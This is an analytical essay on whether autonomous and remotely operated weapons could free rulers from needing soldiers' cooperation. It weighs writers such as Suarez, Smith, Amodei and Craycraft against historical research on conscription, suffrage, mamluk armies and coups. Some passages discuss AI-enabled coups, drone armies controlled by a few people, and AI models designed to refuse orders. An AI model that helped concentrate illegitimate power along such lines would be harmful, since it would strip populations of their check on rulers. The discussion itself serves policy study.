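# Autonomous weapons and the state's need for its population in using armed force

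## What the argument claims

Until recently, no ruler, elected or not, could fight a war or hold down a country without persuading, paying or compelling large numbers of people to carry rifles, drive lorries, guard palaces and confront crowds. Many historians and political scientists think this dependence gave ordinary people some power over their rulers, because kings who needed soldiers granted rights and regimes fell when their soldiers refused to shoot. Since about 2013, several writers, including a novelist, an economics blogger, the head of an AI company and a serving US Army officer, have argued that armed robots could end both the dependence and the power it gave people.

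### Danger, decisions and headcount

*Force projection* is the ability to use or threaten organised violence where a ruler wants it. Armed forces mostly use the term for operations abroad, but here it also covers operations at home, which matter just as much to the argument. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A *remotely operated weapon* has no one aboard, but a human operator chooses its targets from a distance. *Robotic force* means armed machines of either kind, on land, at sea or in the air. Newspapers call nearly all of them drones, which makes three different changes hard to tell apart.

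The crew of a Reaper, a large American drone, flies it from a ground station, out of danger. But a person still picks the target, as the thriller writer Daniel Suarez stressed in his TED talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (Suarez, 2013). Drones also still leave people with work to do. According to the talk's transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, the US drone fleet produced 71 hours of video for analysis in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could review.

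The two automatic sniper stations that Suarez showed his audience, which then stood in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, are a closer example of taking people out of the decision. Each could identify a human target and fire on it, one of them at more than a kilometre. A human still authorised every shot, though the machines could work without this. If the authorisation were removed, a station would immediately become an autonomous weapon, while the army around it would stay almost the same size.

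Removing people from the force altogether is a much bigger step, and no army has taken it. The best-known description comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who asked CBS News viewers in February 2026 to suppose an army of ten million drones, "all coordinated by one person or a small set of people" (transcript by The Singju Post, 2026). If each drone needed its own operator, this army would need ten million people, more than any army now has. If one operator could supervise a hundred drones, it would need 100,000, which is still a large army whose members could have grievances. The number would fall to ten only if one person could supervise a million drones, not counting the people who build, arm and repair them.

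Autonomy matters to the argument mainly because it could reduce the number of people who must cooperate for a given amount of force, a change called *decoupling*. Autonomy does not guarantee decoupling, as the Korean guns show, and a remotely operated fleet with very few operators could partly achieve it without autonomy.

### Numbers, consent and blood

Force ties a ruler to the population in three ways, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from running them together.

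The state depends on its population partly because it needs enough people to fill the ranks. This need influences rulers mostly before they use force. A ruler who needs half a million recruits has a reason to offer them something, whether pay, land, pensions or the vote.

The state also needs the people in its ranks to consent to obey, most of all when the order is given. Their consent is especially important at home, where a ruler relies on *enforcers*, the soldiers and police who use violence against people inside the country. Enforcers can refuse or join the other side, which political scientists call *defection*.

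The last is blood. Soldiers' deaths carry a political price, and the ruler pays it afterwards, when families and voters count the losses.

A weapon can cut one of these ties and leave the others alone. The Reaper spares the blood of the side that flies it, but its crew can still refuse. A Korean sniper station without its human check would remove the need for one soldier's consent but barely reduce the number of people needed. The small drones used in the war in Ukraine don't always keep their pilots safe, because the pilots work close enough to the front for the enemy to attack them (Kingston 2025, an essay in the online magazine UnHerd). Governments can also loosen a tie without a new machine. The United States did so when it replaced conscription with a volunteer army, which put some distance between most voters and the fighting.

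A machine also needs different properties to cut each tie. To cut the tie of blood, it only has to operate with no one aboard. To cut the tie of consent, it has to be obedient, and to cut the tie of numbers, it has to be cheap and plentiful and need little tending. News that a new robot has fought well is therefore weak evidence about politics until one knows which ties it cut.

### The argument in steps

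The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

| Step | Claim | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Force projection has needed the cooperation of many people. | Why rulers have needed their people to fight |
| 2 | This need gave those people leverage over their rulers. | Why rulers have needed their people to fight; Soldiers who refuse orders |
| 3 | Machines can replace those people. | How far machines now replace people in combat |
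| 4 | The need will not reappear elsewhere with the same effect. | Ruling and seizing power with fewer supporters; Military power without a large population |
| 5 | So rulers gain freedom of action at home and abroad. | The same two sections, and Threats and wars that cost fewer lives |

If even part of the conclusion holds, someone has to decide who may command such forces and within what limits. "Rules for autonomous weapons and for who commands them" covers the treaty talks and domestic laws that deal with these questions.

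Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and one can be true without the other. Pharaohs and tsars needed many soldiers but conceded little to them. Premise 3 is a claim about technology, and whether it is true changes from year to year. Premise 4 gets the least attention and probably matters most. Robots need mines, chip plants, electricity, programmers and a great deal of money, all of which involve people. If a ruler comes to depend on factory workers and taxpayers instead of soldiers, the population may keep its leverage and exercise it through work and taxes.

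Much of the argument depends on the words "with the same effect." A ruler who depended on 5,000 engineers instead of 500,000 conscripts would still need people, but could pay the engineers very well and watch them closely, and any concessions they won might not help anyone else. Their refusal to work would also take longer to have an effect. A mutiny stops a massacre immediately, whereas a strike at a drone factory doesn't affect the drones already built. A critic who thinks the population would keep its leverage therefore has to show that the ruler would depend on a broad part of it, and that a refusal to cooperate would take effect soon enough to matter.

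### Versions of the argument

Suarez gave the simplest version of the argument about numbers. Around 1400, he said, the best weapons were expensive to build and maintain, and whoever had them could dominate the populace, so power was concentrated at the very top of feudal society. With gunpowder, the number of people a leader brought to the battlefield came to matter more than who they were. Armies grew, leaders came to rely on more of their people, and they began to share power. Weapons that need very few people could undo this, "possibly reversing a five-century trend toward democracy". He expected remote control to be a passing stage, partly because nobody could watch all the video, an enemy can jam the link between drone and operator, and governments would like weapons that nobody can trace to them. The point about jamming has held up well, and Kingston gives it as one of the reasons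 armies now invest in autonomy.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, argues that the change depends on the cost of robot armies. Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, called the last several centuries the Age of the Gun. The version for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, illustrates this with a farmer who, after two weeks' training, shoots a nobleman who has prepared for war all his life. Tanks and bombers can destroy infantry, but they cost so much that guerrillas with cheap rifles could still wear down the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq. Smith therefore argues that robots able to beat soldiers would change little until robot armies cost less than infantry "at any scale", because only then would large numbers of people stop being a deterrent.

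Smith also changed who poses the threat. His Robot Lords are rich private owners, and the state hardly figures. This led him to defend premise 4, which Suarez had passed over. He argued that if robots do both the work and the fighting, the rich don't need the rest of the population as soldiers or workers, and can refuse to pay the taxes that might have supported everyone else. He compared this to countries such as Saudi Arabia, whose governments depend more on natural resources than on their people's labour and put much money and effort into preventing revolt. He conceded that mass armies had served tyrants too, but argued that Stalin and Mao still had to win people over, which a tyrant with robots would not need to do.

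In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), which Asia Times carried, Smith called this the most prophetic post he had ever written. In May 2026 he declared in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* that all warfare is now drone warfare. The military half of the forecast has done well, and Kingston cites an estimate that drones cause 70% of casualties in Ukraine. No Robot Lord has emerged, and the political half is still untested because human pilots fly most of those drones for two states that keep very large armies.

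The consent version appeared soon after Suarez's talk in *Near-Term Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which noted that soldiers, unlike drones, can revolt. Suarez had left this out. Even Hitler had to convince people, and having to convince them may protect everyone else. One commenter objected that soldiers also torture and rape without orders, which a drone would not do, and that an army can keep a log of each step of a drone's decision. Another answered that soldiers do such things to people they regard as the enemy, and that it is much harder to make them see their own countrymen that way. The discretion that lets a soldier refuse orders also lets him commit crimes nobody ordered, and which matters more probably depends on whether the army is used abroad or at home. Another reply disputed premise 4, arguing that drones that return fire would be so expensive to build and maintain that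 thousands of people must work on them at some stage. The same commenter then partly withdrew the objection, observing that in the Second World War factories replaced aircraft faster than air forces could replace pilots.

Amodei has since brought the consent version to a far larger audience. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, he wrote that autocracies today are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, since humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He imagined millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He fears too few "fingers on the button". He thinks democracies are also at risk, because tools that need few operators make it easier to get around their rules against turning the army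 on the public, a danger that research on AI-enabled coups had also raised. A balance between rival powers would not solve the problem either, because each could still repress its own people.

The argument assumes a kind of AI that Amodei defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and running in millions of copies. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably more, and he noted that most weapons in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. He gave the CBS interview during a dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any legal purpose, while the company refused two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the interview, Amodei said he was not "categorically against" fully autonomous weapons and that the country might need them if its adversaries had them. He objected that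 current AI is too unreliable and that nobody had settled who, in an army of drones, "can say no". A week later, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported the same warning and stated more plainly that human soldiers follow orders but can question or refuse unlawful ones. Amodei's framing calls for some caution because he was a party to the dispute and sells the technology, though his essay also names AI companies among those who might abuse such power.

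His company, Anthropic, has tried an unusual answer in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its AI model Claude should behave. The document gives premises 1 to 3 almost in order: people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, enough refusals could stop them, and AI could make those people unnecessary. It then asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If that worked in weapons, premise 3 would still hold for the number of people a state needs and the lives it must risk, but it would fail for consent, because whether the machines obeyed would depend on how they were designed.

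In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the idea of machines with their own sense of right and wrong, but sees a problem with it. Such machines might act like the East German border guards who did not shoot in 1989, or like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it up. But somebody has to choose what the machines will refuse to do, and an army has good reason to distrust machines whose values a private supplier chose. The power to withhold force would then pass from thousands of soldiers to whoever trains the model, rather than return to the population.

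In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants*, an essay in Small Wars Journal, US Army policy strategist Major Bradley Craycraft (2026) argues that mass armies created a "blood-equity contract", in which the state needed the people's bodies and gave them rights and a shared national identity in exchange. He borrows from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the idea that a state at war rests on its government, its army and the passion of its people. Craycraft argues that robots remove the people from this arrangement, and that with no coffins on the evening news, the threshold for violence drops and politicians can keep up small wars indefinitely. He nevertheless thinks any army that wants to survive a major war needs cheap autonomous weapons. Smith and Amodei picture rulers who grow stronger as they stop depending on their people, whereas Craycraft thinks a republic that no longer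 has to win its people's support loses its long-term strength.

These writers disagree about the history they all rely on. Suarez credits gunpowder and cannon with breaking feudal power, Smith credits the handgun, and Craycraft starts with English longbowmen at Agincourt in 1415. Kingston dates the political influence of organised citizens from the French Revolution, nearly four centuries later. Their disagreement casts some doubt on the claim that a weapon caused the political change, and the long gap between their dates leaves plenty of room for other causes.

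Kingston, writing in October 2025, extends the argument furthest beyond the battlefield. He writes that political power comes from the capacity to make weapons as well as from their use. Strikes and walkouts have let workers influence the owners of industry, but he doubts that this influence will replace lost military leverage, and he points to China's "dark factories", which are so fully automated that they run with the lights off. His advice to Britain, however, suggests that the state would still need cooperation from engineers and foreign companies. He recommends a programme of public education in drones because, in his account, a technically competent population helped Ukraine stay free. He also warns that buying weapons and software abroad gives suppliers leverage, since they can withhold upgrades or disable a machine remotely.

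## Why rulers have needed their people to fight

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in book VI of the *Politics* that fighting men win power for the class they come from. He thought a strong oligarchy was likely where the country suits cavalry, because the city's safety depends on horsemen and only the rich can keep horses. Heavy infantry goes with a wider oligarchy, since a man needs some money for armour. Light troops and rowers come from the poor, so a city that relies on them leans towards democracy. Aristotle advised oligarchs who feared this to train their own sons as light troops rather than arm the poor, who often won when a city fell into civil war. The oligarchs would then have light troops without owing the poor a share of power.

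Max Weber, the German sociologist, emphasized discipline over equipment. "The basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character," he told students in Munich around 1920. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) opens with this line. Weber was thinking of the hoplites, Greek spearmen who fought in close formation, and of the guild armies of medieval towns. Drilled foot soldiers beat aristocratic champions, so communities had to arm commoners, who gained political power as a result.

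In the 1950s, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced a measure for this idea, the *military participation ratio*, which is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. He expected societies to become more equal as the ratio rose. His cases go back to early Rome and to the Chinese kingdoms that fought one another between 480 and 221 BC. He thought rulers had most to fear from a sullen population when the state was fighting for survival, because they most needed willing soldiers then. But he treated the strictness of command as a separate variable, so his theory allows for an army of millions with no political voice.

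Carroll Quigley, an American historian, came closest to the present argument about robots. He argued that a majority can force a minority to give way when weapons are cheap and easy to learn, but that a well-armed minority can rule when weapons are expensive and take long training. He called the first kind amateur weapons and the second specialist weapons. Noah Smith's Age of the Gun is much the same idea. Writing in the 1960s, Quigley thought tanks and aircraft had already ended the age of amateur weapons, and he expected democracy to suffer as a result. Many more countries have become democracies since then, so weapons alone cannot have determined whether countries became democratic.

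### What a ruler pays for an army

The American sociologist Charles Tilly added taxation to this argument and explained how rulers' needs gave their subjects bargaining power. A king at war needs men and taxes, and his subjects can withhold both. Peasants hide their sons and their grain, conscripts desert, and merchants move their capital to another town. The king can send troops to collect them, but those troops also need pay, and men who guard tax collectors can't fight at the front. At some point a deal takes less money and fewer men than another expedition. A town accepts a tax if the king agrees to summon its representatives, or a province sends recruits if he confirms its courts. Tilly thought that many European rights and assemblies began as unplanned by-products of such deals.

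A king has to bargain with his people only if he can't get the means to fight elsewhere. Tilly observed in a 1985 essay that many newer states outside Europe got weapons and money from foreign patrons, and so built strong armies without having to bargain with their own people.

Tilly's account does not explain why a ruler should pay in votes. Pay, land or pensions would leave him in charge. Ticchi and Vindigni, who are economists, answer this with a formal model. A rich elite governs and a poor majority fights. The country wins a war only if enough of the poor fight hard, which is costly to them and which their officers cannot fully observe. Defeat takes a fraction δ of everyone's income for ever. An elite with income *A* that offers its soldiers nothing keeps *A* in the year of the war and (1 − δ)*A* in every year after it. If β is the weight it gives to next year's income relative to this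 year's, doing nothing once war has come is worth

*A* + β(1 − δ)*A* / (1 − β).

The elite compares this with two ways of making the soldiers fight. It can share income while keeping power, or it can give up power by extending the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes as high as it can. Sharing income is cheaper, but the soldiers may not believe the promise. They can punish a broken promise only by fighting badly in the next war, which is a distant threat during a long peace. If the elite extends the vote just after a war, while another still looks likely, it remains bound by that decision when war becomes less likely. If the risk of war were the same in every year of peace, extending the vote would have no advantage over promising money.

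Soldiers' rights do not simply rise with a ruler's need for soldiers. When δ is small, the elite concedes nothing and accepts the risk of defeat. When δ is very large, the elite fears defeat so much that its promise of money becomes believable, and it keeps power. It grants soldiers the vote only when δ is between these extremes and fighting is burdensome enough for them.

Ticchi and Vindigni support the model with cases rather than a statistical test. Prussia had no natural borders and was in constant danger. After Napoleon beat its army at Jena in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and introduced conscription. Under Bismarck, a united Germany introduced sickness and accident insurance and pensions between 1883 and 1889, but a voting system weighted by wealth kept Prussia's elite in power until 1918. Britain and the United States, which were separated from their enemies by sea, extended the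 vote. Latin American states fought few large wars in the twentieth century and developed neither stable democracy nor much of a welfare state.

The theory fits these countries' histories less closely than it appears to. Nobody has measured δ for them, so one can choose whatever level of danger matches each country's history. France was about as exposed as Germany, yet by Ticchi and Vindigni's account it returned to universal conscription and became a democratic republic in the same year, 1875. They also list the dates at which all adult men and women could vote in nine European countries, to show how often this came with a major war. But four of them, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, completed their suffrage between 1915 and 1919 although they stayed out of the First World War.

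Rulers could also offer people something other than money or votes in return for fighting. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites with mass armies provided more public goods, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common national identity. A state that can persuade its conscripts that the war is their own may be able to offer them less.

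### Railways and the size of armies

If numbers gave people leverage, it matters when rulers began to need large numbers of them to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; journal version 2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and studied the 443 cases in which one of them was at war in a given year. They compared each country before and after three dates: 1789, for the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms; 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways; and 1970, for the arrival of modern cruise missiles.

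The size of wartime armies did not change detectably in 1789. After 1859 they were larger by about two million men on average, and the share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points. After 1970 armies were smaller by about 1.2 million, and the share fell back by two points. One explanation is that food limited the size of earlier armies. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but somebody had to carry their supplies or they had to live off the land, and an army of a million would soon have eaten everything within reach. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed. Revolutionary France raised 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak, but this was only 2.7% of its people. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

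Onorato and colleagues then replaced the dates with more direct measures. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or somewhat over 30,000 once they allowed for population, wealth, literacy and democracy. In a wider sample of sixty countries since 1816, the figure was between 7,000 and 11,000. The evidence they cite suggests that governments which took over their railways went on to build less track, which counts against the possibility that states built railways because they wanted large armies. Between 1813 and 1917 Britain's army grew by 1,231%, while its navy, which did not travel by rail, grew by little more than 150%.

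The length of railway track accounts for almost all of the jump in the size of armies after 1859, but for less than half of the jump in the share of the population who served, so something else also led states to enlist a larger share of their people. The explanation that missiles ended the mass army is weaker still, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the effect of missiles disappears when both world wars are left out of the data.

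These dates fit poorly with the simple explanation based on guns. In wartime the great powers had on average 1.8% of their people under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth, 1.7% in the nineteenth and 3.4% in the twentieth. Small states with many foreign troops, especially Sweden, raise the earliest figure, but the averages don't show the long rise we would expect from Suarez's account of gunpowder. Several states also conscripted poor men long before giving them a vote. Sweden did so from 1617 and Russia from the early eighteenth century. Across most of Europe, richer men could escape service or buy a substitute until well into the nineteenth century. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a conscript army.

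The case for a bargain over numbers is therefore strongest for only about a century, from the 1860s to the 1960s. Even then, the influence may have run both ways. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform, although their armies were not larger in absolute terms. Rights may have made it easier to find soldiers, as the bargain implies, or governments that already had consent may have been able to ask for more soldiers.

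### Votes for conscripts

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of the idea that rulers grant rights in exchange for military service. It covers every country and year since 1817 for which it has data and in which some men still lacked the vote, 1,371 observations in all. It examines the 47 occasions on which a government extended male suffrage to a new class.

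Conscription might lead to democratic reform for two reasons, which can be told apart by the scope and timing of the reform. If governments give votes in return for service, conscription should bring the vote to men but no wider reform, and should do so during wars, when conscripts are dying. If governments fear armed men, conscription should bring broader democratic reform, especially just after a war, when soldiers come home with training and grievances.

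The first explanation did better. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the male vote in a given year was about 1.5%, at war or not. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. At these last two rates, the chance of an extension would be about 9% over four years of peace and 40% over a four-year war. Conscription had no such association with reforms that gave the vote only to women, who were hardly ever conscripted, or with transitions to democracy in general. Ingesson and colleagues give an example from the American Civil War in which the exchange was almost explicit. Immigrants who declared they meant to become citizens could vote, and the same declaration made them liable to the draft.

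The sample has only 47 events, and few of them happened in countries with both conscripts and a war. The measure also defines concessions broadly. Germany gave all men a vote for its parliament in 1871, and Ingesson and colleagues treat this as a clear instance of the bargain. Ticchi and Vindigni regard the same Germany as an autocracy because Prussia's elite controlled the upper chamber, which held the real power, so a soldier's vote could have very little influence.

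The vote could also be taken back. After the Civil War the Republicans argued that black men had earned it by fighting for the Union, and General Sherman declared that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot." But once the emergency had passed and federal troops had left, Southern states kept most black citizens from voting for generations. The Supreme Court did not strike down the whites-only primary elections that had helped them do this until 1944, in the middle of another mass war. A *New York Times* reporter thought at the time that the common sacrifices of the war had changed the Court's mind. The need for soldiers seems to have helped black Americans both times, but it did not protect them in the long interval between.

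Women's suffrage fits the bargain less well. President Wilson called it a war measure in 1918, and Ticchi and Vindigni see it as a reward for work in factories and on the home front. But Britain's reform that year excluded women under thirty, including many who had made shells. France conscripted about a fifth of its population in the First World War and relied on women to replace the men, but did not let women vote until after the liberation in 1944. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) found that the most common route, taken by 44% of the countries that enfranchised women, was to extend the vote to them gradually after some men already had it. In these countries, politicians in competitive elections supported reform when they expected women to vote for them.

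### Soldiers from elsewhere

Long before robots, rulers could hire foreigners to fight in place of their own subjects. Foreigners made up about half the army of the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, and over four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. With enough money, a small country could field an army as large as that of a much bigger one.

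Rulers who hired soldiers still needed money to pay them. The Dutch Republic, which relied heavily on foreign soldiers, was unusually free for its time because its government needed the merchants who paid the taxes and lent it the rest of the money. Spain's kings also hired foreigners, but they had silver from America and could give less weight to the assemblies of Castile. The historian Brian Downing, whom Ticchi and Vindigni cite, argues that the wars of this period destroyed parliaments across much of the Continent. Hiring soldiers therefore freed a ruler from his subjects only if he could also pay the soldiers without his subjects' consent. This is premise 4 of the argument in its early modern form.

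Muslim rulers went further with the *mamluks*, slave soldiers imported from non-Muslim lands. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and in the Islamic world. There was little difference in the eighth century, but Christian kings later came to stay in power much longer than sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers recruited their armies. A European king raised his army through feudal lords, who could demand limits on his power in return, and these limits made rule more stable. A sultan with mamluks did not need local notables to raise an army, so the notables had little to bargain with.

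On this account, a ruler who no longer depends on his subjects still depends on his soldiers, who can plot against him more easily because there are far fewer of them. The Egyptian sultan as-Salih died in 1249, during a crusade. According to LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate*, a group of his mamluk soldiers murdered his son and heir and put his widow on the throne. Their successors ruled Egypt themselves for more than 250 years. Robots would not seek power unless somebody gave them that goal, but the few people who control them may well seek it.

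Succession rules offer a rival explanation for the short reigns. In *Storm from the Steppes*, Daniel Steven Smith (2025) studied more than 300 dynasties between 1000 and 1799 and found that rulers lasted about fifteen years on average where son followed father, and about six where other rules applied. Clear succession leaves less to fight over. He argues that such rules survived mainly in places out of reach of the cavalry armies of Inner Asia, whose success depended on a capable adult commander rather than an orderly inheritance. Dynasties 2,000 kilometres from Inner Asia had reigns roughly 50% longer than those within it. The Mamluk Sultanate, the most important case here, had no hereditary principle and suffered frequent coups, so the effects of recruitment and succession are hard to separate. Even if Blaydes and Chaney are right, the people who gained from Europe's arrangements were lords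 with castles, while most peasants got nothing.

### Millions of soldiers without rights

The Soviet Union under Stalin had one of the highest participation ratios in history. It put about 34 million people in uniform during the Second World War and lost more than eight million of them. The survivors did not gain new political rights when they came home, so high participation alone is not enough to produce rights.

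Stalin made some concessions when the war was going badly. He allowed the Orthodox Church to choose a patriarch again in 1943, and propaganda spoke more of the motherland and less of the Party. Noah Smith is right that even Stalin had to win people over to some extent. But after the victory, the security police sent many returning prisoners of war to camps or labour battalions. Collective farmers, whose villages had supplied much of the infantry, had no general right to an internal passport until the 1970s.

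Stalin could use terror to make soldiers fight, which the elites in Ticchi and Vindigni's model cannot do. In the model, a soldier who shirks loses only his future share of the benefits. Soviet military tribunals sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death during the Second World War, and special detachments behind the lines stopped men from retreating. The German invaders also starved prisoners and burned villages, which left people little reason to prefer defeat. A ruler who can punish easily, or whose enemy is worse than he is, can have a mass army while making few political concessions.

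China's Communists at first gave more in return for military service. Onorato and colleagues note that men fought for them in the 1940s while land reform was stripping landlords of their privileges. Within about a decade of winning, the Party had moved most of the peasants' new land into collectives. Soldiers in the model fear this kind of broken promise, and the peasants had no vote with which to prevent it.

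### After the mass army

Britain ended conscription around 1960, the United States in 1973, and France around the end of the twentieth century. All three remained democracies and none began to take away the vote, which suggests that the vote did not depend from year to year on the need for conscripts.

Conscripts do not seem to have protected democracy. Ingesson and colleagues found no relationship between conscription and either the survival of democratic governments or coups against them. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. Officers lead coups, and they are professionals with or without conscription.

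Rights seem to be easier to keep than to win. Once poor men can vote, parties compete for their support, and a politician who proposed to disenfranchise them would have to win an election first. The last half-century shows that democracy can survive when the state needs far fewer soldiers. But the smaller armies since 1970 still consist of people, as do the police, and most states could bring back the draft in an emergency. The period therefore provides very little evidence about whether democracy would survive in a state whose soldiers cannot refuse orders.

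The economic half of the bargain may have lasted less well. In work that Ingesson and colleagues cite, Scheve and Stasavage found that governments raised taxes on the rich so steeply in the twentieth century because they had to compensate the people who fought the two world wars. The top rate of American federal income tax was 70% for most of the 1970s and is now 37%. There are many other explanations for the fall, including the mobility of capital and a change in economic ideas. But it is also what one would expect if voters kept their votes but lost the once-powerful argument that the rich should be taxed more to compensate those who fought.

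### Numbers, taxes or revolt

Many scholars doubt that military service was the main reason poor men got the vote. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) covers the whole world since the first representative institutions. Using strikes, riots and demonstrations as signs of danger to the government, Przeworski concludes that the lower classes got the vote because of the threat of revolution, while women got it because of electoral calculation.

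Domestic unrest is an unreliable measure of the threat of revolution, because people may also protest when they sense that reform is coming. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen avoided this problem in *Workers of the World, Unite!* by looking at revolutions in neighbouring countries. A rising in Paris could frighten a government in Brussels, but Belgian plans for reform were unlikely to have caused it. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution in Europe between 1820 and 1938 was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. That would raise a yearly chance of 4% to just under 7%. The relationship was stronger where the countries were close or shared a language, as one would expect if news of revolution spread fear. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war itself triggered reform.

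These findings and those of Ingesson and colleagues are hard to separate around 1918, when many of the reforms happened. In 1917, with the war going badly, Germany's Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote once it was over, much as the bargain predicts. But defeat and a revolution that began with mutinous sailors brought democracy. Britain's electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million in 1918, two years after conscription began and one year after the Russian Revolution, and politicians had both in mind.

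My reading of the balance would be too neat if it named a single cause.

Rulers' need for large numbers of soldiers did help extend the vote, but mainly during mass wars between the 1860s and the 1960s, and terror or a sufficiently frightening enemy could cancel this effect. The need for taxes is older, and it gave power to people with property even where rulers hired their soldiers abroad. As an explanation for why poor men gained the vote, the threat of revolt has at least as much support as military service, and it also covers cases such as Britain in 1832, where there were no conscripts to reward.

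The threat of revolt still depends on soldiers, because a crowd in the capital frightens a government only if the government cannot count on its troops to clear the streets. If the population's leverage came largely from fear of revolt, it depended less on how many men the army needed than on whether those men would obey an order to fire on their neighbours.

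## Soldiers who refuse orders

Most dictators leave everyday repression to the police and specialised security services. These forces are too small and lightly equipped to put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people, so a ruler who faces one has to call in the army. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik, 2012) explains that dictators are wary of doing so because the weapons and privileges that enable soldiers to crush a regime's opponents also enable them to turn on the regime.

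When a ruler orders soldiers to clear a square, they may shoot, demand something first, stay in their barracks or take power themselves. Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The consent version of the argument about robots goes further than Hume by assuming that a ruler's dependence on his guards also protects everyone else.

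### The price of a loyal army

A ruler can reduce the danger from soldiers by keeping them weak. Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small and poorly equipped, barred its members from joining even the ruling party, and relied on the police. On the few occasions when they needed troops, such as during a national strike in 1978, the soldiers returned to barracks immediately afterwards. This worked until the winter of 2010–11, when protests overwhelmed the police. By Svolik's account, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled the country.

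Egypt's rulers, by contrast, relied on the army for repression from 1952 onwards, and it acquired its own businesses and a large say in politics. In 2011 the army removed President Hosni Mubarak and then tried to write its privileges into the new constitution.

Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) models this dilemma formally. In the model, the army's power depends on how serious a threat the ruler faces from organised and possibly violent opposition. If the threat is small, the ruler doesn't need the army and can keep it under control. If the threat is very large, the ruler gives the officers whatever they ask for, and they have little reason to stage a coup. Cuba was close to this extreme in 1936. President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools, so the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress expected a coup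 if it refused, so it complied.

Between these extremes, the government and the military bargain by taking risks. Officers threaten to intervene, the government defies them to test whether they mean it, and sometimes one side goes too far. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out one army chief in 1998, while he was still popular after a landslide election victory. He tried to dismiss the next one in 1999, after his popularity had faded, and the army deposed him. The model predicts that armies will intervene most often when the threat from the population is moderate, and Svolik's data on military interventions support this.

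*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models what a rich elite must pay to keep its army loyal. The elite wants to prevent democracy because poor voters would tax it. It can allow democracy anyway, or it can build a strong army to prevent it. If it builds the army, it can pay the soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive, or pay them badly and risk one.

A simplified version of the calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a coup would succeed with probability *p* and would then bring each soldier an income of *M* a year, while a failed coup would leave him with nothing. A soldier who cares only about income will stay loyal if his yearly wage *w* satisfies

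*w* ≥ *pM*.

If *M* is 100 and *p* is 0.2, a wage of 20 is enough. If the elite gives the army better weapons to handle larger crowds, and this raises *p* to 0.5, the wage has to rise to 50. A stronger army therefore costs more even if it has no more soldiers.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the elite accepts democracy when inequality is low, because voters would not take much of its wealth. When inequality is high and repression is likely to work, the elite may pay the army enough to keep it loyal, but under some conditions the elite does better to risk a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues think something like this happened in Guatemala and El Salvador, where elites built armies to repress the poor and the armies grew strong enough to set up their own dictatorships. Costa Rica, by contrast, disbanded its army in 1949 and remained a democracy.

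A foreign threat can make a promise to soldiers believable, as in Ticchi and Vindigni's model of wartime concessions. Without such a threat, soldiers expect a new democracy to cut the army as soon as it can. By the same logic, soldiers would have less reason to trust a new democratic government if robots took over national defence.

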